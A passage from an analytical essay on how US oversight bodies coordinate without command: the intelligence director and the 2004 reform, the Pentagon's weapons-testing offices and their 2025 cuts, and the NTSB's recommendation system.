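Tenet had addressed the memo only to CIA officials and to Joan Dempsey, his deputy for managing the wider group of agencies. Dempsey took out the passages on covert action and faxed the rest to the heads of the main agencies. Kenneth Minihan, who ran the NSA, thought it applied only to the CIA. CIA officials thought Tenet meant it for everyone else, because they believed they were already doing all they could. Zegart adds that the FBI apparently never received it.

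The Commission took the episode as evidence of how little authority the director had. He received no appropriation for the other agencies and had little insight into how they spent their money. But the Commission also criticised how Tenet used the authority he had. He never worked out which linguists, analysts and collection systems a war on al-Qaeda would need, or what they would cost. He told the Commission that his strategy was to rebuild the whole CIA. Tenet (2005) later rejected similar criticism from the CIA's inspector general, who in his view had not understood how scarce resources were or what he had to overcome to get more.

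Tenet's memorandum gave nobody a task or a deadline, so it might have failed even if he had commanded every recipient. Inside the CIA, where he had command, he tried and failed to greatly enlarge the Counterterrorist Center, which had five analysts assigned to Osama bin Laden on September 11, 2001.

The Commission also describes a failure that a request to the NSA could have avoided. In late 1999 the NSA analysed communications associated with men called Khalid and Nawaf, who later took part in the attacks. Its own database held enough to identify the second man as Nawaf al-Hazmi, and the State Department's records would then have shown that he had an American visa. The NSA did not think that researching identities was its job. It responded energetically to requests, but nobody asked it to identify these men. The Commission doubted that putting the two men on a watchlist would by itself have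 prevented the attacks. Still, the case shows that access to information on request is of little use to a coordinator who does not know what an agency holds.

The agencies could also cooperate well without any change in the law. In the last weeks of 1999, information about terrorism reached officials across the government, and even some local police departments and airport managers. The FBI, which normally shared almost nothing, took part. The Commission credits public worry about computer failures at the turn of the millennium and well-publicised arrests in Jordan and at the Canadian border. This cooperation, which Tenet's memorandum had not achieved, faded after a few weeks, once the alert had passed.

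### Reasons to keep the agencies apart

The 9/11 Commission wanted to replace the Director of Central Intelligence with a stronger official. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, this national intelligence director would have received the appropriation for national intelligence and divided it among the agencies, giving the coordinator control over their money.

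Military commanders had reason to object to central control. They use some of the same satellites and intercept stations as officials in Washington, and they need the results quickly. A director who answered mainly to the president might give them too little support. The Army's voice teams in Korea, which did well outside AFSA's control, are evidence for this view. Six panels studied intelligence reform in the mid-1990s, and only the Consortium for the Study of Intelligence argued against centralising. It held that earlier efforts had failed because the departments had reasonable needs of their own. Central control had suited the Cold War, when the Soviet nuclear threat mattered most, better than it suited the 1990s, when regional and tactical needs grew.

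In the 1990s, loose coordination benefited military commanders but weakened long-range analysis. In 1995, while the agencies' budgets were shrinking, President Bill Clinton told them to put support for military operations first. Commissions later complained that intelligence had become narrower and more short-term.

A second argument for separate agencies is that they check one another, much as Landau's overlapping units do. Warner acknowledges that the 1947 arrangement guaranteed friction and duplication, but he also sees a "potentially healthy competition" in it. A single, agreed judgment can also be weak. John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, oversaw the national estimates, which set out the agencies' joint view of a subject. He told the Commission's staff that negotiation watered them down. Other officials valued the estimates because producing them brought disagreements into the open.

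Thirteen separate agencies offer a useful second look only if more than one of them studies the question, and this hardly happened with al-Qaeda. The 9/11 Commission's *The Performance of the Intelligence Community* records that the agencies produced no comprehensive estimate on terrorism after 1997, when an update left out dramatic new information about the group. By 1998 one analyst in the Counterterrorist Center had written a long paper on bin Laden's organisation. Her supervisor split it into four parts and gave them to other analysts, who had still not finished two of them in September 2001.

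Warner's last reason is political: dispersed agencies keep the president's intelligence adviser from monopolising the advice that reaches the White House or gaining dangerous power at home. In 2001 he expected the loose system to last until a crisis forced the parties to cooperate in new ways, because everyone had changes they would not tolerate.

### The 2004 law

Even after the September 11 attacks, the departments that housed the intelligence agencies kept much of their power to block changes. In November 2004 Duncan Hunter, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, helped hold up the reform bill because he feared it would interfere with the military chain of command. President George W. Bush signed a compromise, the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, on 17 December.

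The law divided the old job in two. The Director of National Intelligence became the president's chief intelligence adviser and head of the group of agencies, while a separate director ran the CIA. The split dealt with the complaint that the coordinator favoured his own agency, but it also took away the only large intelligence staff he had commanded.

The new director had more power over the budget than any predecessor since Carter's order. The law required the director to "develop and determine" the national intelligence budget, whereas the 1992 Act had required the director only to develop and approve it. The Commission had proposed giving the money to the director, but it still went to the departments, which had to pass it on as the director instructed.

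With the approval of the White House budget office, the director could also transfer money between agencies without the consent of the department that lost it. In any year, these transfers had to total less than $150 million from any one department or agency, and less than 5% of its national intelligence funds. Larger transfers needed the department head's agreement. The $150 million limit was under 1% of the national program of 1997. A transfer could not end a procurement program. Staff could move for up to two years, under procedures that the director and the departments had to agree on.

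Section 1018 protected the departments more broadly. It instructed the president to issue guidelines ensuring that the director would use the office's powers in a way that "respects and does not abrogate" department heads' legal responsibilities. A Defense Secretary who disliked an instruction could therefore argue that it intruded on his duties. The director had powers well beyond budget certification but not command, and could not settle that argument alone.

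### An office with borrowed staff

The reform's effect is hard to establish, partly because nobody can observe the attacks that would have happened without it. When the new office was about two years old, Zegart reported a consensus in Washington that the agencies were improving. She was unimpressed, since doing better than on 10 September 2001 was a low standard. She also saw little evidence that better intelligence explained the absence of another attack on American soil. However, much of her evidence concerned the FBI's failure to modernise, so it is less useful for judging the new director.

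In 2009 Dennis Blair, the third director of national intelligence, lost an early dispute over the office's authority. He claimed the right to choose someone other than the CIA's local chief as his representative in a foreign country. Leon Panetta, who ran the CIA, resisted, and the White House sided with Panetta.

The office still grew, to about 2,000 people by January 2025, many of them on loan from the agencies it coordinated. Republicans and Democrats came to agree that it was too big, but not on what to do about it. In August 2025 the director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a plan to cut the staff by nearly half within weeks, according to MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs*. More than 500 people had already left. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* puts the target at around 1,300 staff, a cut of about a third. Tom Cotton,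 the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed a cap of 650 full-time employees.

Gabbard left in June 2026, and President Donald Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing finance official with no national security experience, acting director. In his first round of cuts Pulte dismissed six people and sent 45 back to their home agencies. By July the office had lost about 200 people since the start of June and was little more than half its 2025 size, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. The cuts largely spared the counterterrorism centre but fell heavily on the National Intelligence Council, which writes the joint assessments. The office therefore lost capacity in the work that most needs a coordinator. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees accepted that the office could be smaller but warned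 that further large cuts could endanger its mission.

The cuts are weak evidence about whether the office had been useful. Trump was hostile to the intelligence agencies for his own reasons, and Mike Casey, a former counterintelligence chief in the office, said the administration had fired people without rethinking what the office does.

*Trump’s new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil* (Lillis, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 dispute between Pulte, the acting director, and John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, over how much to black out in classified documents that the White House planned to release. Pulte wanted to publish more. According to its sources, he backed down and began deferring to Ratcliffe, who was already in effect the president's main intelligence adviser, a role the 2004 law gave to the Director of National Intelligence. Pulte's inexperience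 makes this an extreme case, but Blair had far more experience and also lost to the CIA. The result of both disputes depended on whom the White House supported.

The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton, a former federal prosecutor who now also leads an AI task force, as director on 28 July 2026 by 51 votes to 47. By October he was trying to return the office to its "traditional" work of coordinating the agencies, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*, which relays New York Times reporting. Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026) summarises a November report by NBC News that he was asking some of the departed staff to return. He had started with people on loan from other agencies, which would presumably have to agree to lend them again.

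## The Pentagon's weapons testers and the test ranges they do not own

Unlike the intelligence chiefs, who had to coordinate agencies that collect information, the US Defense Department has to coordinate evaluation itself. The Army, Navy and Air Force buy the weapons, own most of the ranges where they test them and employ most of the people who run the tests. Two small central offices oversee this work. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether a weapon works under combat conditions, and the Test Resource Management Center reviews the ranges' budgets and plans.

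### Who owns the ranges and who pays

A test range is an area of land, sea or airspace with instruments that record what a weapon does. In 2011 the Defense Department counted 24 ranges as major because they had unique equipment that several services used. According to GAO's *Weapons Acquisition Reform* (2011), they included White Sands in New Mexico and the Pacific Missile Range Facility in Hawaii. The services run these ranges and pay their overheads, and each weapon program pays the direct costs of its own tests.

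Testing has two stages. The service developing a weapon manages developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still changing the design. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the finished weapon under realistic combat conditions. Each service has its own organisation for operational testing. The Army's gets its money through the managers of the programs it tests, as the National Academies explain, and those managers want their weapons to pass.

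The White House budget office's 2006 review, *Test & Evaluation Programs*, found no strong evidence that another arrangement would work better. It also rated the testing system "Results Not Demonstrated" because the Defense Department had no long-term measures of how well its ranges or evaluations performed.

### From test plan to production

Congress created the testing director's post in September 1983, after the Senate voted for it 91 to 5. Senator Warren's office (2026) attributes that majority to scandals over poor testing, including the M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam.

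Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the president appoints a civilian, whom the Senate must confirm, to direct the Pentagon's weapons testers. The president may dismiss the director but must tell Congress why. The director and staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons and can take their views straight to the Defense Secretary, but they depend on the Secretary, who controls their budget and staffing.

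The director's first power is to approve test plans. A service may not begin operational testing of a major weapon until the director has confirmed in writing that the plan and its funding are adequate. The director also decides how many copies of the weapon the service must buy for the test. The director does not command the ranges and cannot order one to run a test. But a major weapon cannot go into full production without the test, so a program manager has a strong reason to resolve the director's objections.

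The director's second power is access to data. The services must promptly report the results of all their operational tests, and the director may send observers to the preparations and the test. The director may also see any record in the department that "the Director considers necessary", so the owner of the data does not decide what is relevant. The Director of Central Intelligence never had such broad access to the military's records. The law also keeps the manufacturer's employees out of the test, except in jobs they would do in combat, and does not let a computer simulation replace a field test.

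The services still needed reminding of the law, so the office, known as DOT&E, quoted it to them in a memorandum that also set out what the director expected, including both raw and processed data (DOT&E, 2010).

After the test, the director writes a report on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Roughly, a weapon is effective if it does its job and suitable if troops can operate it and keep it working. The defense committees of Congress receive the same text as the Secretary. Under the U.S. Code, the department may not make the final decision to go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batches, until the committees have the report.

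The rule requires only that the report be delivered, so even a highly critical report satisfies it. A Secretary could read that a weapon is neither effective nor suitable and order full production the next day. That decision would hurt the Secretary politically, because Congress, which votes the money, would have read the same finding.

The director has no ranges, but the director's office tried early on to influence what the services' ranges could do by paying for better test equipment. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1990) found that this program was outside the director's mission, because the services were primarily responsible for planning and budgeting for test resources, and that the director had not coordinated it adequately with them.

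### An anti-aircraft gun and a drone

The Sergeant York was an Army anti-aircraft gun with two radar-directed cannon on a tank chassis. The Army was already buying it when it underwent more operational tests in 1985, the year the first testing director, John Krings, took office. Krings concluded that the gun had not adequately protected friendly troops in simulated combat and had broken down too often. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in August 1985.

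Pressure also came from members of Congress and journalists, who had attacked the gun for years. But Krings's findings were the best evidence Weinberger had, and they came from outside the Army, which wanted to keep the gun.

In autumn 2001 the director's office reported that the Air Force's Predator drone was neither operationally effective nor suitable, citing trouble in poor weather and inaccurate targeting locations. The Air Force was already using the drone and kept buying it anyway. Armed Predators flew over Afghanistan that autumn, and the aircraft became a mainstay of the wars that followed.

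The drone's faults were real, but commanders had nothing else that could watch a road for a whole day and preferred a faulty drone to none, so the Air Force did not simply ignore good advice. Commanders could learn about the faults from the report, but it could hardly stop a purchase that the Air Force had already begun. In 2006 Congress added a rule for weapons that reach troops before the full-production decision, requiring the director to report as soon as practicable after the department decides to use them.

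Two cases cannot show how often the director's findings change a decision. GAO similarly could not judge the influence of a sister office for developmental testing, because the office did not track whether programs followed its recommendations.

### Certifying other people's budgets

The Test Resource Management Center comes from the defense act for 2003, which became law in December 2002. Its main tool is budget certification, which the U.S. Code sets out as a sequence:

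1. Each service sends its proposed testing budget to the Center before sending it to the comptroller, who assembles the department's budget.
2. By 31 January, the Center's director tells the Defense Secretary whether the proposed budgets are adequate. A second certification covers whether they give balanced support to the department's long-term plan for test facilities.
3. If the Center has not certified a budget as adequate, the Secretary reports to Congress by 31 March on what the department proposes to do about it.

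None of these steps raises the budget. The Secretary may answer an "inadequate" finding by explaining why the money must go elsewhere. A separate law ended the third step's requirement to send Congress the report at the end of 2021, so a finding of inadequacy no longer has to go beyond the Secretary. The Center's director also reports to the under secretary for research and engineering and lacks the testing director's independence.

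To comply with the 2002 law, the services raised their range operating budgets by more than 50% in fiscal 2006, and the Center certified the budgets for 2006 and 2007 as adequate. Much of the increase probably replaced fees that weapon programs used to pay, because the same law required the department to cover the ranges' overheads centrally and charge users no more than the direct cost of a test. The sources do not separate the effect of certification on the budgets from that of the funding rule.

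The standard for balance was also low. According to the White House review, a budget counted as balanced if investment programs addressed more than 80% of the needs in the long-term plan. If they addressed between 50% and 80%, it was "balanced but improvement needed", so budgets could leave nearly half of the needs unmet without being labeled "not balanced".

The fiscal 2012 budget was a harder test. Late in the budget cycle, the services received orders to hold their civilian workforce at its 2010 level, and they took much of the saving from the ranges. The budget gave the major ranges $5.7 billion for 2012 to 2015, 17% less than the $6.9 billion in the previous year's plan. Certification did not keep this cut out of the president's budget. GAO visited 12 ranges and found that some were already using modernisation money to pay running costs, or making repairs only after something broke.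 The services had not yet worked out which tests they might have to give up.

Part of the trouble was that nobody could say precisely what an adequate range budget was, because the services had no common measures of how well their ranges performed. The Center sponsored an effort to develop some, but the early versions were unsuccessful and, according to the services, not well received. The services' objections had some merit, since a range for torpedoes and a range for lasers have little in common. But without common measures, a finding that a budget is inadequate rests on one office's opinion, which another office can dispute.

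GAO also suggested that Congress consider letting the Center share staff and money with the developmental testing office, which the same official had headed since April 2011. GAO later closed the suggestion as not implemented.

### The ranges that stayed apart

Each service built ranges for its own weapons, so some ranges overlapped. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1990) put the testing budget for fiscal 1989 at about $5 billion, including $4.1 billion for the major ranges. GAO warned that these figures could be too high or too low because the Defense Department did not add up all its testing costs in one place.

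As defense budgets fell after the Cold War, the services tried to consolidate test facilities by agreement, through a process they called "reliance", in which one service would use another's facilities. After three years, GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1993) found some savings but little progress in consolidating ranges worth $25 billion, and concluded that the department had missed potentially significant savings.

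The base-closure round of 1995 offered a better chance. Congress had passed special laws in 1988 and 1990 to overcome the usual obstacles to closing bases. An independent commission reviewed the department's list and sent its own list to the president, so no single member of Congress could save a local base. For 1995 the department also set up cross-service groups to look for facilities the services could share, as GAO's *Military Bases* describes. The groups covered five areas, including test and evaluation.

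The groups could only offer the services alternatives, and the services still chose what to recommend. The groups for laboratories and test facilities took a narrow view of their task. They first proposed minor shifts of work that gave little opportunity to close a whole base. The commission itself then considered a range of alternatives for test facilities, but GAO reports that this led to no significant closure or realignment.

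Officials later explained to GAO that the department had studied laboratories and test centres separately, although the two might have shared sites, and that each service had tried to protect its own facilities. After all four closure rounds, officials expected the laboratories to have about 35% more capacity than they needed. GAO gave no comparable percentage for the test ranges. But *GAO questions base closure savings* (Government Executive, 1998) reports that GAO still named research and test facilities among the places where excess capacity was clearest.

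GAO had proposed that in the next round the groups start a year before the services made their own plans, so that the services could not settle their lists first. Each group would also receive a target for reducing capacity at the outset. The department did not adopt the proposal at the time because Congress had authorised no further round.

The record so far suggests the services blocked sensible mergers, but one merger plan was a bad idea. The department proposed to consolidate its open-air ranges for electronic combat, where aircraft practise jamming and evading enemy radar. GAO's *Electronic Combat Test Consolidation* found that the plan would eliminate a range with unique advantages and keep two whose capabilities overlapped. Humidity, fog, terrain and blowing dust all affect the equipment, so testing in different environments provides information that more testing in one place cannot.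 By Landau's argument, the range to be eliminated provided useful redundancy, while the overlap between the other two was mere duplication.

In 2014 Congress gave the Center a stronger power over changes of this kind. A service must now submit a business case and get the approval of the Center's director before it expands, closes, merges or cuts back significant test facilities. The director can use this power to block a bad merger but not to start a good one, because a service that prefers to keep its range as it is has nothing to submit. The Center is therefore better able to preserve ranges than to remove overlap.

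### The order of 27 May 2025

The testing director's office was small before 2025 and became much smaller that year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025) ordered it cut to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, with at most one civilian from the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of the civil service. Contractors had to stop work within seven days. Hegseth put Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, in charge.

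Hegseth's reason was that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. In a speech that November, he made the broader argument that the department would accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk to troops waiting for them. The Predator gives this argument some support.

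The table shows the office's authorised civilian posts, as listed by GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
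| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Sources differ on the office's size before the order. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) cites 126 authorised civilian posts, also from GAO's review. In May 2025 a defense official counted 82 civilians and 12 military staff, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The order removed 63% or 76% of the civilian side, depending on which figure is used. About a sixth of the original posts had returned by January 2026, according to GAO's table.

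Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the order "reckless and damaging". Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross later asked which studies had supported it and who had calculated the $300 million. According to their letter, by May 2026 the department had given Congress no justification for the order and had not delivered the analysis of its effects that Congress had required.

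Such an analysis would have had to address whether the work was "redundant". The director's staff review the results of tests that the services have already run and assessed, so their job necessarily involves some overlap. The memorandum gave no count of the faults that only the director's staff had raised, or of the tests they had made more demanding.

### Fewer programs under review

The number of weapon programs under the director's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Some programs were removed because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary, so the staff cuts do not explain every removal. The load on the remaining staff still grew. According to GAO's table, there were about three programs for each civilian post in May 2025, nearly six in June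 and just under four in January 2026. These ratios understate the increase because they leave out the contractors who had also gone.

GAO interviewed the office's action officers, who each follow a group of weapon programs. They said they had taken on more programs, or programs in fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. GAO accepted that the changes had streamlined some processes. It identified no weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office missed because of the cuts, though it would be early to find one. The officers may not be impartial about the loss of their own colleagues, but their account of the workload matches the figures.

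The office's access to data also suffered, although the law on access had not changed. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre, held the central collection of raw test data under a contract with the department. When the work stopped, action officers could not use the collection for about two months. Their right to see every record in the department was of little help while the contractor holding the records was under orders to stop work. GAO asked whether the department should build its own repository.

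The reorganisation eliminated all the deputy director posts held by senior executives. GAO found that these executives had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of the weapon programs.

Another concern is the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for buying weapons that skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the director oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on this route, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 for more oversight of them. Action officers told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid operational testing. The Air Force did something similar in 1950, when it called all its intercept stations mobile to keep them out of the Armed Forces Security Agency's control. The director, though, may by law designate a program as major, which brings it under the rules on test plans and reports. But the director's office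 has 45 civilian posts, so each new designation takes staff away from another program.

The law had long required the director to have "sufficient professional staff", but this did not prevent the cuts. Congress responded in the defense act for 2026, which requires the Secretary to request enough money each year for the director to carry out the office's duties, and to provide for support from research centres. Senator Warren's office argues that the department is not meeting these requirements. As with the Center's certifications, someone still has to decide what counts as enough.

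### The reports go offline

The director's annual report, due to Congress by 31 January, describes the past year's tests and the faults they revealed. The report for fiscal 2025 came out in March 2026, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Advises Completion Of Adequate Testing For Large Penetrator Smart Fuze*. The office used it to urge the Air Force to keep paying for tests of a new fuze for its largest bunker-busting bomb.

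On 30 July 2026 Amy Henninger, by then the director, took 25 years of these unclassified reports off the public website. Readers now need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check. The department's reason was that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). That risk is plausible, since each report lists the faults of many weapons. But any serious adversary presumably already has copies of documents that were public for up to 25 years, so the restriction protects future reports much better than old ones.

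Congressional committees still receive the reports by law, so the director can still reach the members who vote on funding, though no longer the public. How much this matters depends on how often members act without outside pressure. Warren and Norcross, who both sit on armed services committees, demanded that the department restore the reports and asked for answers by 26 August. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), published on 31 August, describes the reports as still available only to people with an access card. Officials also took the reports down briefly after the 11 September 2001 attacks, but they kept giving printed copies to news organisations.

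## The US accident investigators who can only recommend

The Pentagon's testing director can hold up full production of a weapon until the services have tested it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in aviation, rail, shipping, pipelines and road traffic, has no comparable power. It hears appeals from pilots and mariners who have lost their licences, but it cannot ground an aircraft type, fine a manufacturer or write a regulation. Even so, recipients have carried out 82% of its closed recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, which suggests that a body can be effective without command.

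### Apart from the regulator

Congress set up the board in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, expecting a single investigative agency to do more for safety than a separate one for each kind of transport. The department also housed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, so the board could end up investigating part of its own department. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, which became law on 3 January 1975, took the board out of the department. Congress reasoned that no agency could do the work unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other.

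The president appoints the five members and the Senate confirms them. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, no more than three may come from one party, and the president may remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Despite that protection, President Trump dismissed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown sued.

The NTSB must send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, and the U.S. Code bars other agencies from requiring that they approve it first. The Pentagon's testing director has no such safeguard. Congress gave the board $145 million for fiscal 2026, according to the NTSB's *Draft FY 2026–2030 Strategic Plan* (2026).

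### From the wreckage to the vote

The U.S. Code lets the board's investigators enter an accident site and "do anything necessary to conduct an investigation" once they show credentials and a written notice. Nobody may move the wreckage of a civil aircraft except as the board's regulations allow. The board's investigation takes priority over any other federal investigation, except in major ship accidents. If the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chairman, finds signs of an intentional crime, priority passes to the FBI, but the board may continue its own investigation.

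Only the board may decide what kind of test to run on the wreckage, who will run it and who may watch. It also owns some of the most important equipment, and in 2025 its laboratories read out 529 recorders and other electronic devices and completed 210 reports on materials.

The board has statutory access to records, backed by subpoena. If a company disobeys, the board can go to a federal court, which can punish continued refusal as contempt. The board can also order operators and government agencies to answer written questions by a date it sets. In 2024 Congress added a power to require design specifications and performance data from manufacturers and their suppliers, so that the board can run its own simulations of an accident. These last two powers go further than ordinary statutory access and come close to command, though only over information, because the owner has to do some work for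 the investigator.

Even so, the board can have trouble getting what it needs. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Two months later Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the board, told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not named the workers on its door team. Boeing supplied the names that day. The board could not have obtained a record of the plug's opening even by subpoena, because the factory never made the required one.

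Each investigating group writes a factual report, which goes into a public file called the docket. Staff then draft the analysis, and the board members debate it and vote on the probable cause at a public meeting. Other agencies may help gather facts but may not take part in that decision. According to slides on the National Academies website, the final report is not admissible in court, which may make companies slightly more willing to cooperate.

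Few accidents go through the full procedure. The board's members voted on 18 of the 1,436 reports it issued in 2025, and staff completed the rest under delegated authority.

### Interested parties

The board has about 400 employees for some 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, so it borrows experts from the organisations involved, as the NTSB's *The Party System* describes. The FAA is by law a party to every aviation investigation. The board chooses the other parties for their technical knowledge, typically the airline, the manufacturers and the unions. Their engineers work in groups led by board staff and check the factual reports. They take no part in the analysis but may propose findings and recommendations, and the board publishes these proposals.

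The people who know most about a failed part often work for the company that made it. Salon (1999) pointed out that airlines, manufacturers and pilots' unions all have an interest in deflecting blame. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* found that the party system works well under most circumstances, but that its inherent conflicts of interest may jeopardise an investigation's integrity or appear to. According to AVweb's *NTSB Accident Investigations*, survivors never become parties because the board thinks they have no expertise to offer, although passenger groups could hire consultants if the board let them.

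The board replies that the parties have knowledge it cannot get elsewhere and that it limits them to establishing facts. It bars lawyers from taking part, and its guidance calls party status "a privilege" that "confers no rights". In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information in the door-plug case because the company had discussed the investigation with journalists. A year later it found that Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight had caused the accident and that poor FAA surveillance had contributed, even though both were parties to the investigation.

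Norman Mineta, who had overseen the board as chairman of a House aviation subcommittee, gave Salon another defence. He said each party has to convince the others, and he could not recall one that had withheld information. This check works best after an airline crash, where the manufacturer may suspect the crew and the pilots' union may suspect the aircraft. It works less well when a small private plane crashes, the pilot dies and the manufacturer is the only party that knows the design. The board sent investigators to only 242 domestic accidents and incidents in 2025. The Arnolt Center's *Fly By* quotes critics who believe that staying away, especially from fatal crashes, threatens the board's independence.

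A party can also influence an inquiry without taking part in the analysis, for instance by not mentioning a test that would have embarrassed it. Nobody can count such omissions, and the Boeing verdict does not rule them out.

### Ninety days to answer

The board admits that it "can only make recommendations" and press people to act on them. Once it has issued a recommendation, its main legal support is the Secretary of Transportation's duty to reply in writing within 90 days, stating whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. Under the U.S. Code, the reply must include a timetable for whatever the department adopts and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses. The board publishes both the recommendation and the reply in a free online database. The Secretary also reports to Congress every year on unfinished and refused recommendations about airlines and must explain any missed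 deadline. DOT (2026), the Transportation Department's own order, shortens the reply deadline to 30 days for recommendations that the board marks as urgent.

The duty to reply binds the Secretary but not the manufacturers, airlines, unions and other bodies that receive recommendations. The board only asks them to reply within the same time. The section of the law also sets no penalty for missing the timetable.

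The FAA can reasonably refuse a recommendation, because it normally has to weigh the cost of a new rule against the lives it would save, whereas the board can recommend whatever would make an accident less likely. Outsiders can read the published reply and judge whether the FAA made that trade-off well.

### What the 82% counts

The board closes a recommendation when it decides that the recipient has done enough or never will, which usually takes several years. The 82% is the share carried out among the more than 13,000 recommendations closed since 1967, so it leaves out those still open, including some that recipients have resisted for years. The board has issued over 15,700 in total, and counting all the open ones as failures would lower the share to roughly 68%. That would be too harsh, since many of them are recent.

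| What goes into the count | Carried out | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations closed since 1967 | about 10,700 of 13,000 | 82% |
| All issued since 1967, with open ones as failures | about 10,700 of 15,700 | 68% |
| Closed in 2025, annual report | 113 of 125 | 90% |
| Closed in 2025, board's website | 67 of 76 | 88% |
| Aviation only, closed in 2025, annual report | 17 of 25 | 68% |

The annual report and the website give different totals for 2025 without explaining why, but both give a share near 90%. The aviation figure is lower, though 25 cases are too few to show a trend.

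The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* shows little long-run change in the share of recommendations accepted, with 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008. Such a steady rate is probably cumulative, which hides good and bad years. If recipients had refused all 125 recommendations closed in 2025, the cumulative rate would have dropped by less than one percentage point.

The count also weights every recommendation equally. After a seaplane crash killed ten people in Washington State in 2022, the board closed three recommendations as successes because the manufacturer had revised its maintenance manual and sent a notice to operators. Those changes may save lives, but they cost far less than refitting thousands of airliners. The board itself decides what counts as success and accepts alternative measures it considers adequate. Some recipients would presumably have made the recommended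 changes anyway.

The figure understates the board's influence in one respect. In 2025 the board recorded 356 "safety actions", which are improvements that companies or agencies made because of an investigation without waiting for a formal recommendation.

The FAA is the most important recipient of aviation recommendations, and its record is weaker. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* examined recommendations made since 2000 and found that 1,396 of the 1,752 on aviation went to the FAA. Nearly a quarter of those 1,396 ended in unacceptable action or were replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. Of the 187 still open, about a third had received a reply that the board found unacceptable.

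### Fuel tanks, 1996 to 2008

On 17 July 1996 TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people aboard. The FBI suspected a bomb or a missile and ran its own investigation until November 1997, often at odds with the board's. In 2000, after that experience, Congress wrote the present rule on when the FBI takes priority.

The board concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in the centre wing tank, probably because of a short circuit outside it, but never established the source of the spark with certainty. In December 1996 it had already recommended a remedy that did not depend on knowing the source. Airlines could keep the vapour from burning, for example by filling the empty part of the tank with nitrogen, a technique called inerting. The FAA preferred to remove possible sources of ignition and issued a rule for that in 2001. The board objected that engineers could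 not be sure of finding every source.

Cost was the main obstacle. FAA advisory groups with many industry members concluded in 1998 and again in 2001 that inerting would cost too much for the lives it would save. In March 2001 a Thai Airways Boeing 737 exploded on the ground in Bangkok, killing a flight attendant. FAA engineers then found that a tank could hold more oxygen than experts had assumed and still be safe, so a smaller, lighter system would do. The FAA proposed a rule in 2005 and adopted it in July 2008, twelve years after the 1996 crash. The rule exempted cargo planes and gave airlines until the end of 2017 to refit their existing passenger aircraft.

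The wait came partly from the board's lack of command. A board able to order inerting could have overridden the advisory groups and forced airlines to begin years earlier. But in 1996 it would have been ordering a heavy, expensive system, and some of the delay went into finding a better one. The board kept the recommendation before the public until the FAA's own engineers had weakened the case against it. The 82% figure does not reflect how long a change takes, whether twelve weeks or twelve years.

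### The collision near Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a nautical mile from a runway at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. By law, the board investigates accidents involving both military and civil aircraft, with the military participating. If two Army helicopters had collided, the Army would have decided what information to hand over.

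On 7 March, 37 days after the crash, the board published two urgent recommendations because helicopters on one route passed too close to planes using one of the runways. The Secretary of Transportation acted on them at once. The board held a 33-hour public hearing that summer and adopted its final report in late January 2026, with 75 findings and 50 recommendations. AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* summarises the causes as failures of airspace design, FAA and Army oversight, air traffic control procedures and collision-avoidance technology.

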